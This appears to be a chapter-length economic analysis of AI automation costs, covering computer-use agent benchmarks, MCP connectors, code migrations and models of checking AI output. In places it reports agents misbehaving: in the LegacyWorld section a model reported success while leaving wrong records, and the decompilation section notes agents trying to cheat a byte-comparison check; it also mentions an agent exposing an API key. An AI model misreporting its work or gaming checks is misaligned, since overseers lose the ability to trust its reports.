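"Beyond AI Exposure" (2024) identified 414 tasks in a US government database that computer vision could in some way replace, and surveyed people who do the tasks about how accurate a system would have to be. It then estimated the cost of reaching that accuracy and compared it with wages. Only 23% of the pay for these tasks went to work that a system could do more cheaply. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

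In this model, better AI counts as cheaper AI, because almost any accuracy is available at some price. Costs have to fall exponentially for adoption to rise in a straight line, because the value of automating a task ranges from under $1,000 to at least $100 million. If tasks were spread evenly across those five powers of ten, each tenfold cut in cost would make the same additional share worth automating. A tenfold cut takes about ten years if costs fall 20% a year (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy quotes Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, as saying that at this rate most vision tasks would take decades to become economical.

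Roodman found that the price of running a model fell 13-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold cut would take less than a year. However, a customised system also needs images from the workplace, people to label them and engineers to install it. Brookings warns that if the cost of data or staff falls more slowly than the cost of computing, that cost will hold back adoption in many applications.

Sharing a system between firms can make more work worth automating, even if the technology doesn't improve. Brookings estimates that if suppliers sold systems to whole industries at competitive prices, as much as 88% of the pay for vision tasks would be for work worth automating, almost four times the 23% when each firm pays for its own system. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, also consider partial automation and find that about 11% of exposed pay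 is worth automating at the level of a single firm. This figure comes from a different model than the 23%, so the difference doesn't mean that AI has become less economical. Li and colleagues also find that AI services and agents help by spreading fixed costs over many users.

A general model takes this sharing further, because customers with completely different tasks pay for the same training. The annual cost of automating one task can be written as

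$$\text{cost}=\frac{F}{N}+c$$

where *F* is the yearly cost of building the shared model, *N* is the number of tasks it serves, and *c* is everything that each user still pays for separately, including the charge for running the model. As *N* grows, *F/N* becomes very small and *c* decides whether the task is worth automating. For the bakery, *c* once included thousands of labelled pictures and an engineer to train a system on them. With a general model, it might be a camera, a page of instructions with photographs of spoiled ingredients, and a few days of testing.

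Adoption could rise suddenly in this way even if the computer-vision model is right about how cost affects adoption. A general model that cut *c* from $100,000 to $1,000 for many tasks at once would achieve in one step what a steady fall of 20% a year would take about two decades to do. But it would do so only for tasks in which customisation was most of *c*. Brookings found that ready-made general vision models had not removed the need to adapt systems to each user. If a bakery has to pay $20,000 a year for someone to check the system's decisions, cheaper customisation won't make the system worth buying.

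The saving may not be worth $14,400 to the owner either. The checking takes up about 30% of one full-time job, but five bakers share it, so each would gain only about half an hour in an eight-hour day. The owner couldn't eliminate a whole job, so the system pays for itself only if the bakers use the time to make more bread that customers will buy, or if the owner cuts their paid hours.

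## Benchmarks of agents that operate software through the screen

A computer-use agent can spare a firm one kind of customisation, the connector. Suppose the wholesaler asks one to set up the week's payments on the bank's website. The agent consists of a model and a small control program, which work in a loop:

1. The control program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, along with the instructions and a record of earlier steps.
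2. The model chooses an action, such as clicking 640 pixels from the left edge and 410 from the top, or typing an account number.
3. The control program carries out the action through the operating system, as if it had come from a mouse or keyboard.
4. The control program waits for the bank's page to respond and takes a new screenshot. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps.

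Some agents read the structure of the page instead of, or as well as, a screenshot. The structure usually comes from the accessibility tree, a list of buttons, fields and labels that browsers produce for blind people's screen readers. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) gave its shopping agents only this list, because adding screenshots had made agents do worse in earlier experiments.

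Agents that operate software through the screen are slow. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a test of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs, GPT-5.4 averaged 19 steps per task at 16.5 seconds each, or about five minutes per task.

The bank doesn't need to publish an API or change its website, because the website receives the same clicks and keystrokes the clerk would send. OpenAI's announcement for business customers, *GPT-6 Astra*, promises on this basis that companies can use the model in their existing workflows "from day one", without custom integrations.

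### Short tasks

The best-known test of such agents is *OSWorld* (2024), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong. It has 369 tasks in web browsers, office programs and other common software. An agent might have to duplicate two slides or fill in the blank cells of a spreadsheet on a Linux computer. A script then checks the final state of the files and programs. College students completed about 72% of the tasks, with a median time of two minutes per task.

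Claude scored 14.9% in late 2024, according to GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026). XLANG Lab then fixed about 300 reported problems in the benchmark and retested the leading agents, the best of which scored 61% (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). By spring 2026, GPT-5.4 had scored 75%, higher than the students. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at 86% in August and the best system of any kind at 90%.

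Epoch AI's review of OSWorld cites an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues that found half the tasks need at most six actions, such as clicks. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, so the highest achievable score is probably close to 90%. Agents could complete about 15% of the tasks by typing commands in a terminal, and another 30% by replacing much of the clicking with commands and scripts. The concern that agents can bypass the graphical interface applies less to Claude Fable 5, which had no separate way to run code, though an agent can still open a terminal on the screen and type into it.

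### Workflows of an hour or more

XLANG Lab and its collaborators designed *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) to test agents on longer tasks. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim on an old web portal. It has to find receipts in email and bank records, recover an employee's details from an earlier report, respond to a message that arrives midway, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent passes, while full completion requires passing all of them.

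Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the original tests, with a partial score of 54.8%, but it fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, and each attempt cost about $72. In a comparison of several models by task length, none completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. The agents forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. They seldom had trouble with buttons or menus.

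Partial scores rose quickly over the following months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, reports 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives partial scores on a newer version, OSWorld 2.1:

| Model | Partial score, OSWorld 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
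| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

Both companies used only the tasks that work without internet access. GPT-6 Astra gained seven points between the two versions, so part of the apparent progress since summer comes from changes to the test or its settings.

Full completion matters more than a partial score to a company that wants finished expense claims. An agent with a partial score of 89.3% may have finished 89% of the tasks or none of them, depending on how its mistakes are spread. The highest full-completion rate on Steel's OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard is 32%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The same model's partial score was 66.9%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

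The cost of an attempt is also falling. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 beat Claude Fable 5's best result on OSWorld 2.0 at just over a third of the cost.

### Company software

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) tested agents on 729 tasks in three programs that companies use for IT support, software development, and accounts and stock. Working through a browser, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 69%. Because these programs are modern and have good APIs, few firms would need agents to operate them through the screen.

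The wholesaler's problem is closer to the one in *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 28 Windows workflows, many in dental, clinic and business programs of the kind that offer little or no API. After each run, it checked the records instead of relying on the agent's report. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 79% of the workflows correctly. In three workflows (11%), it reported success but left a wrong record or answer, and in the remaining three it failed without doing damage. Kimi K2.5 did damage in 36% of the workflows, while GPT-5.4 did none but completed only one workflow.

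In one run, an agent added a new dental patient and reported success, but the database contained the wrong insurance number. A clerk can retry a task if the agent fails without changing anything, but the dentist may not learn of the wrong number until the insurer rejects a claim.

The agents also had step-by-step instructions from people who knew the workflows, which gave them knowledge that screen access alone doesn't provide. When Reintjes and colleagues replaced these instructions with ones a model had written from a screen recording, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 79% to 50%.

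Newer models would probably do better on both tests. AutomationBench tests whole business tasks, and OpenAI lists it separately from its computer-use tests. Claude Fable 5 scored 17.4% on it, and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

### How mistakes add up over many steps

A simple calculation shows why long workflows are so much harder. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and every mistake is fatal, its chance of completing *N* steps is

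$$S=p^{N}$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent with 99% reliability per step has less than an even chance of success after 69 steps.

Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time. With a 99% chance of success at each step, it would have completed 4% of the tasks, and with a 99.9% chance, 73%. It completed 13.9%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 99.4% per step. This is a rough average because the tasks differed greatly in length and difficulty.

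Real agents can correct some of their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on a share *q* of its steps and repairs a share *r* of these before they cause lasting harm. Its chance of success becomes

$$S=\bigl(1-q(1-r)\bigr)^{N}$$

If *q* is 1% and the agent repairs nine mistakes in ten, it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Repairing 90% of mistakes therefore raises the completion rate as much as making a tenth as many, though repairs take extra time. But the agent can repair a mistake only if it notices it and the step is reversible, such as typing an amount in a form rather than sending a bank payment.

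*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. In *OSWorld 2.0*, every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair. Some mistakes are hard to spot on a screen. For example, an agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, and the result looks almost right. By contrast, a program that rejects a badly formed API request usually returns an error message, which gives the agent a reason to try again.

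Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that it roughly does, so that each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. The task length *t* at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time then follows from its 50% time horizon *h*:

$$t_{99}=h\,\frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5}\approx\frac{h}{69}$$

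An agent with METR's highest time horizon, 27 hours, would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. METR's logistic curve puts that limit at 16 minutes if *β* is 1. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the data, and METR's tasks mostly involve programming rather than using a mouse.

Ord later concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that time-horizon curves can't establish this. If some tasks are easy for an agent and others hopeless, the hopeless ones account for most of the early failures, and the overall risk appears to fall even when it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao reports that in 83% of cases, METR's repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

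*DeskCraft* (2026), a test of professional desktop work, found that Kimi K2.6 often succeeded on one run of a workflow and failed on another. The wholesaler would therefore need to run each job many times, not just a few, before relying on the agent to do it.

### The screen compared with an API

Three of these studies also gave the same tasks to agents that used an API or typed commands. Steiner and colleagues used four simulated online shops and averaged the results of four models from 2025. Bechard and colleagues let agents write their own API calls. *OpenComputer* used 343 tasks that suit both methods.

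| Tasks | Model | Screen or web page | API or commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Average of four | 57% success, $0.52, 291 seconds | 62% success, $0.27, 62 seconds |
| Company software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% success, $3.97 | 79% success, $1.22 |
| Desktop programs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% success, 622 seconds | 67% success, 141 seconds |

The agents that used APIs or commands were over four times as fast as those that used the screen on the shopping and desktop tasks. They cost about half as much on the shopping tasks and about a third as much on the company software. Success rates differed much less, and the agents that used the screen did slightly better on two of the three sets of tasks.

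An API can do only what its maker or a developer has provided for, while a screen designed for staff already covers nearly everything they do. Bechard and colleagues also tested ready-made MCP tools, with which Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 39% of the tasks. One agent found an iPad in a company's catalogue but had no tool for ordering it. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such gaps on 440 desktop tasks. The best agent using the screen completed 59% of them, and the best using commands completed 48%. When the researchers added missing commands, the best score with commands rose to 69%. They call this an upper bound, because they used the test's own checks to decide what to add.

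An agent can also use a command line alongside the screen. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), every model needed fewer steps with both than with the screen alone, on tasks it could complete either way.

Whether a firm should use a connector or the screen for a job depends largely on how often it does that job. Suppose a connector costs $5,000 a year to build and maintain, and saves $2.75 per task, the difference Bechard and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6. It would pay for itself at about 1,800 tasks a year. The wholesaler enters 24,000 invoices a year, so it should pay for a connector for that job, but it sets up payments only 52 times a year and should use the screen for those. If model prices fell 13-fold, the break-even point would rise to about 23,600 tasks a year, unless connectors became cheaper too.

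### Obstacles that the tests remove

The agents in these tests don't have to get past a real bank's security. XLANG Lab found that live websites blocked agents as robots or showed them CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from machines. It switched some tasks to other websites, and for OSWorld 2.0 it built its own versions of email, banking and other services. Most evaluators of the original OSWorld also leave out eight tasks that need a Google account. These choices are sensible for a fair test, but they remove obstacles the wholesaler would face. If the bank sends a sign-in code to the clerk's phone, even a more capable model can't enter it until somebody passes it on. The firm also has to decide whose identity the agent acts under.

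More capable agents do seem to handle unfamiliar software better. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a small model built for operating screens, scored 52% on OSWorld-Verified but only 6% on *OpenComputer*, which uses a wider range of programs. The much more capable GPT-5.4 fell only from 75% to 68%. In-house programs may be harder still, since no model has been trained on their manuals. *OS-Omni* (2026), which covers Windows, Mac, Linux, phones and the web, concludes that current agents are far from reliable across platforms.

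Mistakes also have no consequences in a test, because the researchers discard the virtual computer afterwards. OSWorld gives full marks for the right final state even if the agent did something unwanted along the way. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore adds separate safety checks to some tasks, and in one, an agent uploaded a project as asked but exposed a secret API key. Newer models may be more careful. In OpenAI's own test of computer tasks chosen to provoke such harm, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 22% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra. A high OSWorld score is also weak evidence that an agent resists prompt injection.

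Where no API exists, greater capability can remove the cost of building a connector and replace it with a charge for each run. That charge is falling quickly, and for the wholesaler's weekly bank payments it could be a few hundred dollars a year at the prices Bechard and colleagues measured. But someone still has to give the agent a way to sign in and decide which programs it may open. GPT-6 Astra is off by default for OpenAI's large business customers, whose administrators have to enable it and can restrict it to approved websites and programs.

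## Records of models writing connectors and migrating old software

A firm can do without a connector if an agent works through the screen, but the wholesaler's 24,000 invoices a year justify building one. Optimists argue that the firm needn't pay a developer to build it, because the model can write the code. Models now write such code, and several companies have published their results. How much this saves depends on how much of the integration work was writing code.

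### The arithmetic of connectors

A shared standard such as MCP reduces the code that developers have to write to connect *N* AI applications to *M* tools from *N* × *M* links to *N* + *M* pieces. For ten applications and a hundred tools, an example from AI Central's newsletter article *MCP*, they write 110 pieces instead of 1,000 links. Each additional tool then needs one piece instead of ten links.

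This arithmetic describes the whole industry better than a single firm. The wholesaler has one AI model and three programs (the mailbox, the accounts and the bank), so it needs three links without a standard and four pieces of code with a standard. It gains from the standard only because other people write most of that code. The model's developer writes one piece, and the maker of the accounting software can write another for all its customers. The wholesaler still has to pay for a separate connector for any program that nobody else uses.

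### What MCP covers

Under MCP, which Anthropic published in November 2024, the code on the tool's side is called a server. When an agent connects, the server sends a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool, such as one that creates a bill, and fills in the supplier number, amount and due date. The server passes the request to the accounting program and returns the result. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* notes that the same server works with every major company's models.

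MCP also includes a way for users to sign in to remote servers. But a standard format for supplier numbers doesn't show which of two near-identical supplier records is correct, and MCP doesn't specify when an agent should stop and ask a person. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 applications that use MCP and found no conventions for configuration or human oversight. About 85% listed their servers in a configuration file, but the file had no standard name.

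Large software companies sell some of the missing access controls. AI Central's *MCP Moves From Protocol to Production* describes a Microsoft service that gives an agent the permissions of the person using it. It also describes a Salesforce product in which administrators list the servers that staff may connect to, though someone at the customer still has to choose those servers.

Use of MCP has grown quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, so counts of tool calls are better evidence. Claude made more than 1.2 billion tool calls a month in early 2026, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない*, a report of a talk by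 Soria Parra, who helped create MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many calls in August as in January.

### Connectors generated from documentation

Most MCP servers are simple. *From REST to MCP* (2025) examined 116 official servers, and *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) summarises its results. An existing API at least partly backed 89% of the servers, and 92% of those servers' tools only passed requests on to it. The servers offered a median of 19% of the API's operations.

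Some connector code is simple enough to generate automatically. *From REST to MCP* describes a generator that reads an API's specification, a machine-readable list of the requests a program accepts, and produces an MCP server. Specifications often contain mistakes, which carry over into the server's tools. After an automatic repair step addressed the three most common kinds of defect, 94.2% of the tools worked. If a job needed five such tools and their faults were independent, all five would work about 74% of the time (0.942⁵ ≈ 0.74).

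Still, a connector fault is usually cheaper to deal with than an agent's mistake on the screen. A tool built on a wrong specification fails the same way on every call, so a developer can find the fault with one test and fix it for good, whereas a computer-use agent can click the wrong button on any run.

Gaps in coverage limited the ready-made MCP tools in Bechard and colleagues' tests. Generating a tool for every operation would close those gaps, but models choose less well from a long list, so the generator filtered and merged tools, which shortened the typical list by about a third. Models can instead write their own API calls as needed, which worked about twice as well as the ready-made tools in the same tests.

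Connectors also change after a firm has tested them. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is a census of the 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Among servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised to agents, and 40.6% had done so silently. An agent can read the new list and adapt to a renamed tool, which would have broken a conventional script. But this flexibility can also hide important changes. If a tool that used to save draft bills starts posting them to the accounts, the agent will probably keep using it, and no error message will alert the clerk.

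### Large code changes at Google

Old software sometimes needs rewriting before an agent or other software can connect to it. Google has published the most detailed records of models doing this work. Its advertising business identified users and campaigns by 32-bit numbers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and had to change them to 64-bit numbers wherever they appeared in the code. Developers had earlier spent about two years making this change by hand for one type of identifier.

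Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, describe the system that replaced the manual work:

1. A search tool finds every reference to the identifier, then references to those references, up to five steps away.
2. Simple rules sort the results into places that need changing, places that don't, and unclear cases for a developer to examine.
3. A version of Gemini rewrites each file, with three attempts.
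4. Automatic checks discard versions that don't compile or that fail the existing tests.
5. A developer inspects what is left and sends it to the team that owns the code for approval.

Three developers migrated 39 identifiers in twelve months. The model produced 74% of the 595 code changes, although people then edited about half of those, and it made 69% of the edits, measured in characters. The developers, who had helped to shape the system, estimated that the work took half as long as before, but nobody timed it. The changes went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams. For the two largest migrations, the code's owners also had to roll out the new version gradually and watch for problems, which the system didn't help with.

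*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) also reports that prompting a model was enough only for the simplest migrations, and that engineers usually had to undo some of its changes. Even so, a handful of people finished projects that had been stuck for years. In a later migration of test code, models changed 5,359 files in three months, and developers accepted about 87% of the AI-written code unchanged. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) identifies human review as the main bottleneck there. Amazon's experience appears similar. Ziftci and colleagues cite a study of developers using Amazon's tool to upgrade old Java programs, which found that success depended on people guiding the model.

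Writing code can also be a small part of a migration. When Google adapted its software to run on Arm processors as well as older x86 ones, the teams expected porting the code to be very difficult. In *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025) sorted the resulting 38,156 changes and found that only about 1% adapted the programs' own code. Another 84% edited build and configuration files, often by a single line. Older, rule-based tools had generated 84% of all the changes without any AI. The researchers also gave an AI agent 245 past problems, mostly broken builds and tests, and it solved 30%. The agent used a small Gemini model from 2025, so a current model would probably solve many more.

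The Arm project also made approval easier, though better models contributed little to this. At first, code owners refused to migrate 5% of packages. The refusal rate fell to 0.6% as they came to trust the automation, and in the last phase Google approved the changes centrally. It could do this partly because a monitoring system compared each program on Arm with the same program on x86, and withdrew it from Arm if it crashed more or returned more errors. Few firms have Google's tests, its single shared code repository or a monitoring system like this.

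### A shopping-mall system in Visual Basic

A Brazilian company's system for running shopping malls is closer to what most firms own. It is over twenty years old, has more than 200 client organisations and is written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, move twelve of the system's features to a modern language. The agent got one standard prompt per feature and no human help, and it finished all twelve in an hour for $50.

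Alves, who maintains the system, had first gone through the old code by hand and listed 331 business rules and database operations. Alves then checked how many of them the new code reproduced:

| Complexity | Features | Rules and operations reproduced | Average cost per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 92% | $1.66 |
| Medium | 4 | 81% | $4.97 |
| High | 2 | 47% | $10.23 |

Only one of the twelve migrated features did everything the original did. Of the 100 failures, 94 were omissions and six were code that did the wrong thing. For example, the old purchasing feature emailed the managers who had to approve a new request and waited for their approval. The new version saved the request and contacted nobody. Omissions like this are hard to notice because a program without an approval step still runs smoothly.

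All the rules the agent missed were in the files it was given. It did well where the original programmers had kept the rules together, and badly where they had scattered them through the code behind buttons and forms. A more capable model might well find the scattered rules, so this part of the cost should fall as capability rises. Feedback between attempts would probably have helped too.

The $50 doesn't include the work of finding what was missing. Alves catalogued 36,000 lines of old code, and a second engineer rechecked 160 rules. Without that catalogue, the company would have had twelve features that seemed to work and no way of knowing that 30% of the old behaviour was gone. Old mainframe programs, often written in COBOL, probably pose the same problem on a larger scale, since many of the people who knew their rules have retired.

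### Games rebuilt to the byte

Video-game hobbyists have a much better check. Games are released as machine code, and their developers' readable source code is usually secret or lost. In matching decompilation, hobbyists write new source code until it compiles to the same machine code as the original. This used to take years for many games.

In Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, the creator of decomp.dev, a site that tracked game decompilation projects, says Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could do some of the work in early 2026, but they cost too much and people had to clean up the results. The creator says later models, especially GPT-6 Astra, were faster, cheaper and better at writing natural code. In October, the creator began closing the site's public index because people were using AI to rush through other teams' projects.

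An exact check lets an agent work without a person. It writes a function, compiles it, compares the bytes and tries again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

$$1-0.7^{10}\approx 0.97$$

and the comparison would identify the successful one. Without a check, the hobbyist would have ten versions and no cheap way to choose between them. Real attempts at the same problem tend to fail together, so the gain is smaller than this, but compilers and tests helped other programming agents in the same way. In the talk that ITmedia reports, Soria Parra gave this as a reason why agents took hold in programming first.

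Results are worse when nobody requires the rebuilt code to match the original. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* quotes the site's creator on opportunists who use AI to release "half-baked, barely-functional" versions of games for PCs. But requiring an exact match doesn't make the new code readable, and agents may try to cheat the check. Tom's Hardware reports that agents rebuilding a *Modern Warfare 2* game tried to cheat the byte-for-byte comparison, so the developer had to adapt the set-up.

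### Business integrations with something to compare

A business integration rarely has an original that it must match to the byte, but many have something close:

| Job | What the firm can compare with | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Moving customer records to a new system | Counts, totals and values in the old system | Errors already in the old records |
| Replacing a payroll program | The old program's results for the same staff | Cases that didn't arise in the test period |
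| Entering supplier invoices | The clerk's past entries | The clerk's mistakes, and rules that have since changed |
| Starting a service the firm never offered | Nothing | Whether the result is what the firm wanted |

The wholesaler could have the agent enter last year's 24,000 invoices into a copy of the accounting program, then compare its entries with the clerk's. If the entries differ for every freight invoice for the second warehouse, the clerk is probably following an unwritten rule. A capable model could group the differences and write a question for the clerk about each group. Answering those questions would take far less time than writing a manual from memory.

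The rehearsal would still miss some rare cases. A rule that applies to one invoice in 20,000 has about a 30% chance of never coming up in a year's invoices. The old entries would show that the firm had stopped paying the packaging company, but not that it did so because of a dispute. The firm also cannot rehearse payments this way unless the bank provides a test account.

### Does each new tool take constant effort?

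Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, make the boldest claim about connectors: with a standard such as MCP, adding a tool takes roughly the same developer effort however many tools a firm already has. They expect this to break up large companies, because firms could cheaply combine the services of many small specialists. In their model, the total cost of coordination consists of maintaining links, checking tasks, and governance such as audits. Maintenance costs *aE*, where *E* is the number of links and *a* the cost of maintaining each one. The cost of checking a single task is

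$$v = d\,q\,k^{2} + b\,k^{\gamma}$$

Here *k* is the number of tools the task uses, and *q* is the share of them whose records must agree with one another. The constants *d* and *b* set the cost of each kind of check, and *γ* is below 1 if the firm can reuse its checks. Without a standard, *E* grows with the square of *k*, but a standard makes it grow in proportion to *k*, with each new tool adding only *a*.

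Klein and Wieczorek's only evidence for constant effort is their statement that integration times with MCP "frequently approach" it. The only source they cite for this is Anthropic's description of MCP, which explains how the protocol works but doesn't measure how long integration takes. They leave a proper test to future work and suggest comparing developers' time logs at firms with and without such a standard. They also disclose that they founded a company that builds infrastructure for business agents.

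The claim is plausible for the code itself, since a server that only passes requests on to an API doesn't depend on what else the firm has connected. But the effort can be constant and still be large. Suppose the wholesaler's developer needs four hours to write the accounting connector, and the staff need another 36 to merge duplicate suppliers, write down the freight rules and test the agent on old invoices. A model that wrote the connector without the developer's help would save 10% of the work. Connecting the next program might also take 40 hours, which would be consistent with the claim.

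Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge much of this. They write that most company processes exist only in people's memories, clicking habits and undocumented exceptions, and that their model can't be applied until someone has recorded them. They also list liability and the difficulty of replacing a firm's main record-keeping system as obstacles that agents don't remove. Maintenance is part of *a*, but *a* stays constant only if new versions of the protocol still work with old connectors. Kraishan's census shows that the servers often change even when the protocol doesn't.

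The work of checking records can also grow with the number of pairs of systems. If a supplier's details have to agree in three systems, there are three pairs to reconcile, and with six systems there are fifteen. Klein and Wieczorek therefore exclude core ledgers and similar systems, where records must always agree, from their prediction. The wholesaler's accounts nearly fit this description.

Cheap connectors may add a new cost. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) uses the term "rule debt" for business rules that move out of a company's controlled software and into instructions for agents, where they have no owner, version history or tests. For example, a finance manager might tell an agent not to pay a packaging company during a dispute, settle the dispute in March and forget to remove the instruction. A better model would follow the outdated instruction more reliably, so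 the supplier would still be unpaid in June.

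## Economic models of what it costs to check AI output

A connector passes the agent's entries to the accounting program whether they are right or wrong, so the wholesaler still has to decide how many a clerk should check. In economic models of this decision, a lower error rate often saves less than one might expect, and the saving can disappear if the firm also gives the agent more authority.

### When a check pays for itself

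Suppose the agent gets a share *e* of its entries wrong, and a check that costs *c* catches a share *f* of the errors. If each missed error costs the firm *L*, checking an entry is worthwhile on average when

$$e\,f\,L>c$$

The clerk's two-minute check of an invoice costs $1. Assume the clerk catches 90% of errors and each missed error costs $150, mostly in time spent sorting it out with the supplier. If the agent gets 1% of entries wrong, each check prevents an average loss of $1.35, so the firm should check every invoice. If a better model gets only 0.1% wrong, each check prevents an average loss of 13.5 cents, so the firm should stop checking. The firm's monthly bill for checks and missed errors would fall from $2,300 to $300.

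Now suppose the firm trusts the better model enough to let it release payments as well as enter invoices. The average loss from a mistake rises to $2,000, because a mistake can now send money to the wrong account. Each check prevents $1.80 of losses on average, so checking is worth its cost again, even though the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes as the old one. The monthly bill is $2,400, slightly more than it was with the worse model.

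These are averages. If one misdirected payment could bankrupt a firm, the firm should check even when checking costs more than it saves on average. Finding an error also costs more when errors are rarer. The clerk's checks cost about $111 per error caught when 1% of entries are wrong, and about $1,111 when 0.1% are.

### Proving that an agent needs no checking

Before it stops checking, the wholesaler needs about 3,000 correct entries in a row to be 95% sure that the agent gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. The same reasoning works for any limit. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance that *n* entries in a row are all correct is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% sure that the rate is below *e*, the firm needs a run of correct entries long enough that this chance is at most 5%:

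$$(1-e)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)}\approx\frac{3}{e}$$

For an error limit of 1%, about 300 entries are enough. If the clerk finds one error while testing for a limit of 0.1%, the required sample grows from 3,000 entries to about 4,700. Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half that limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 entries without a mistake.

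The rule also assumes that the clerk spots every error. If the clerk catches only a share *f*, the firm needs about 3/(*fe*) entries. Checking stops paying at an error rate of *c*/(*fL*), so proving that the agent is below that rate takes

$$n\approx\frac{3}{f}\times\frac{fL}{c}=\frac{3L}{c}$$

checks, which together cost 3*L*. In other words, proof that the firm can stop checking costs about three times the loss from one missed error. For entering invoices, this is 450 checks, or about a week's work for the agent. For releasing payments, it is 6,000 checks, or three months' work. The firm would have made most of these checks anyway, so the main cost of proof is the delay.

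Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies the same rule to company finance briefs written by a small Claude model. All 140 briefs were correct, which puts the error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. With the costs Lijo assumed, a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so a firm with those costs could have skipped the check.

### How long to spend on a check

A clerk can glance at an entry or open every attachment, so the cost of a check isn't really fixed. Lijo, an independent researcher who works on AI software, models checking as a search, using mathematics that the US Navy published in 1946. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/*k*), where *k* is the average time it takes to find one. If a missed error costs *L* minutes of work and a caught one takes *R* minutes to fix, the best time to spend on checking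 is

$$V=k\,\ln\frac{e}{e_0},\qquad e_0=\frac{k}{L-R}$$

and below the error rate *e*<sub>0</sub>, it is best not to check at all. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to fix, and ten hours to undo if nobody catches it:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an error after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
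| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | None | 0.1% |

Until the error rate falls below 0.85%, a better model saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, because the person checking it checks less. As long as checking is worth the time, each tenfold improvement saves the same 11.5 minutes. Making errors easier to find does improve accuracy. If the agent marked where on the invoice each figure came from, and this halved the search time, about half as many errors would get through.

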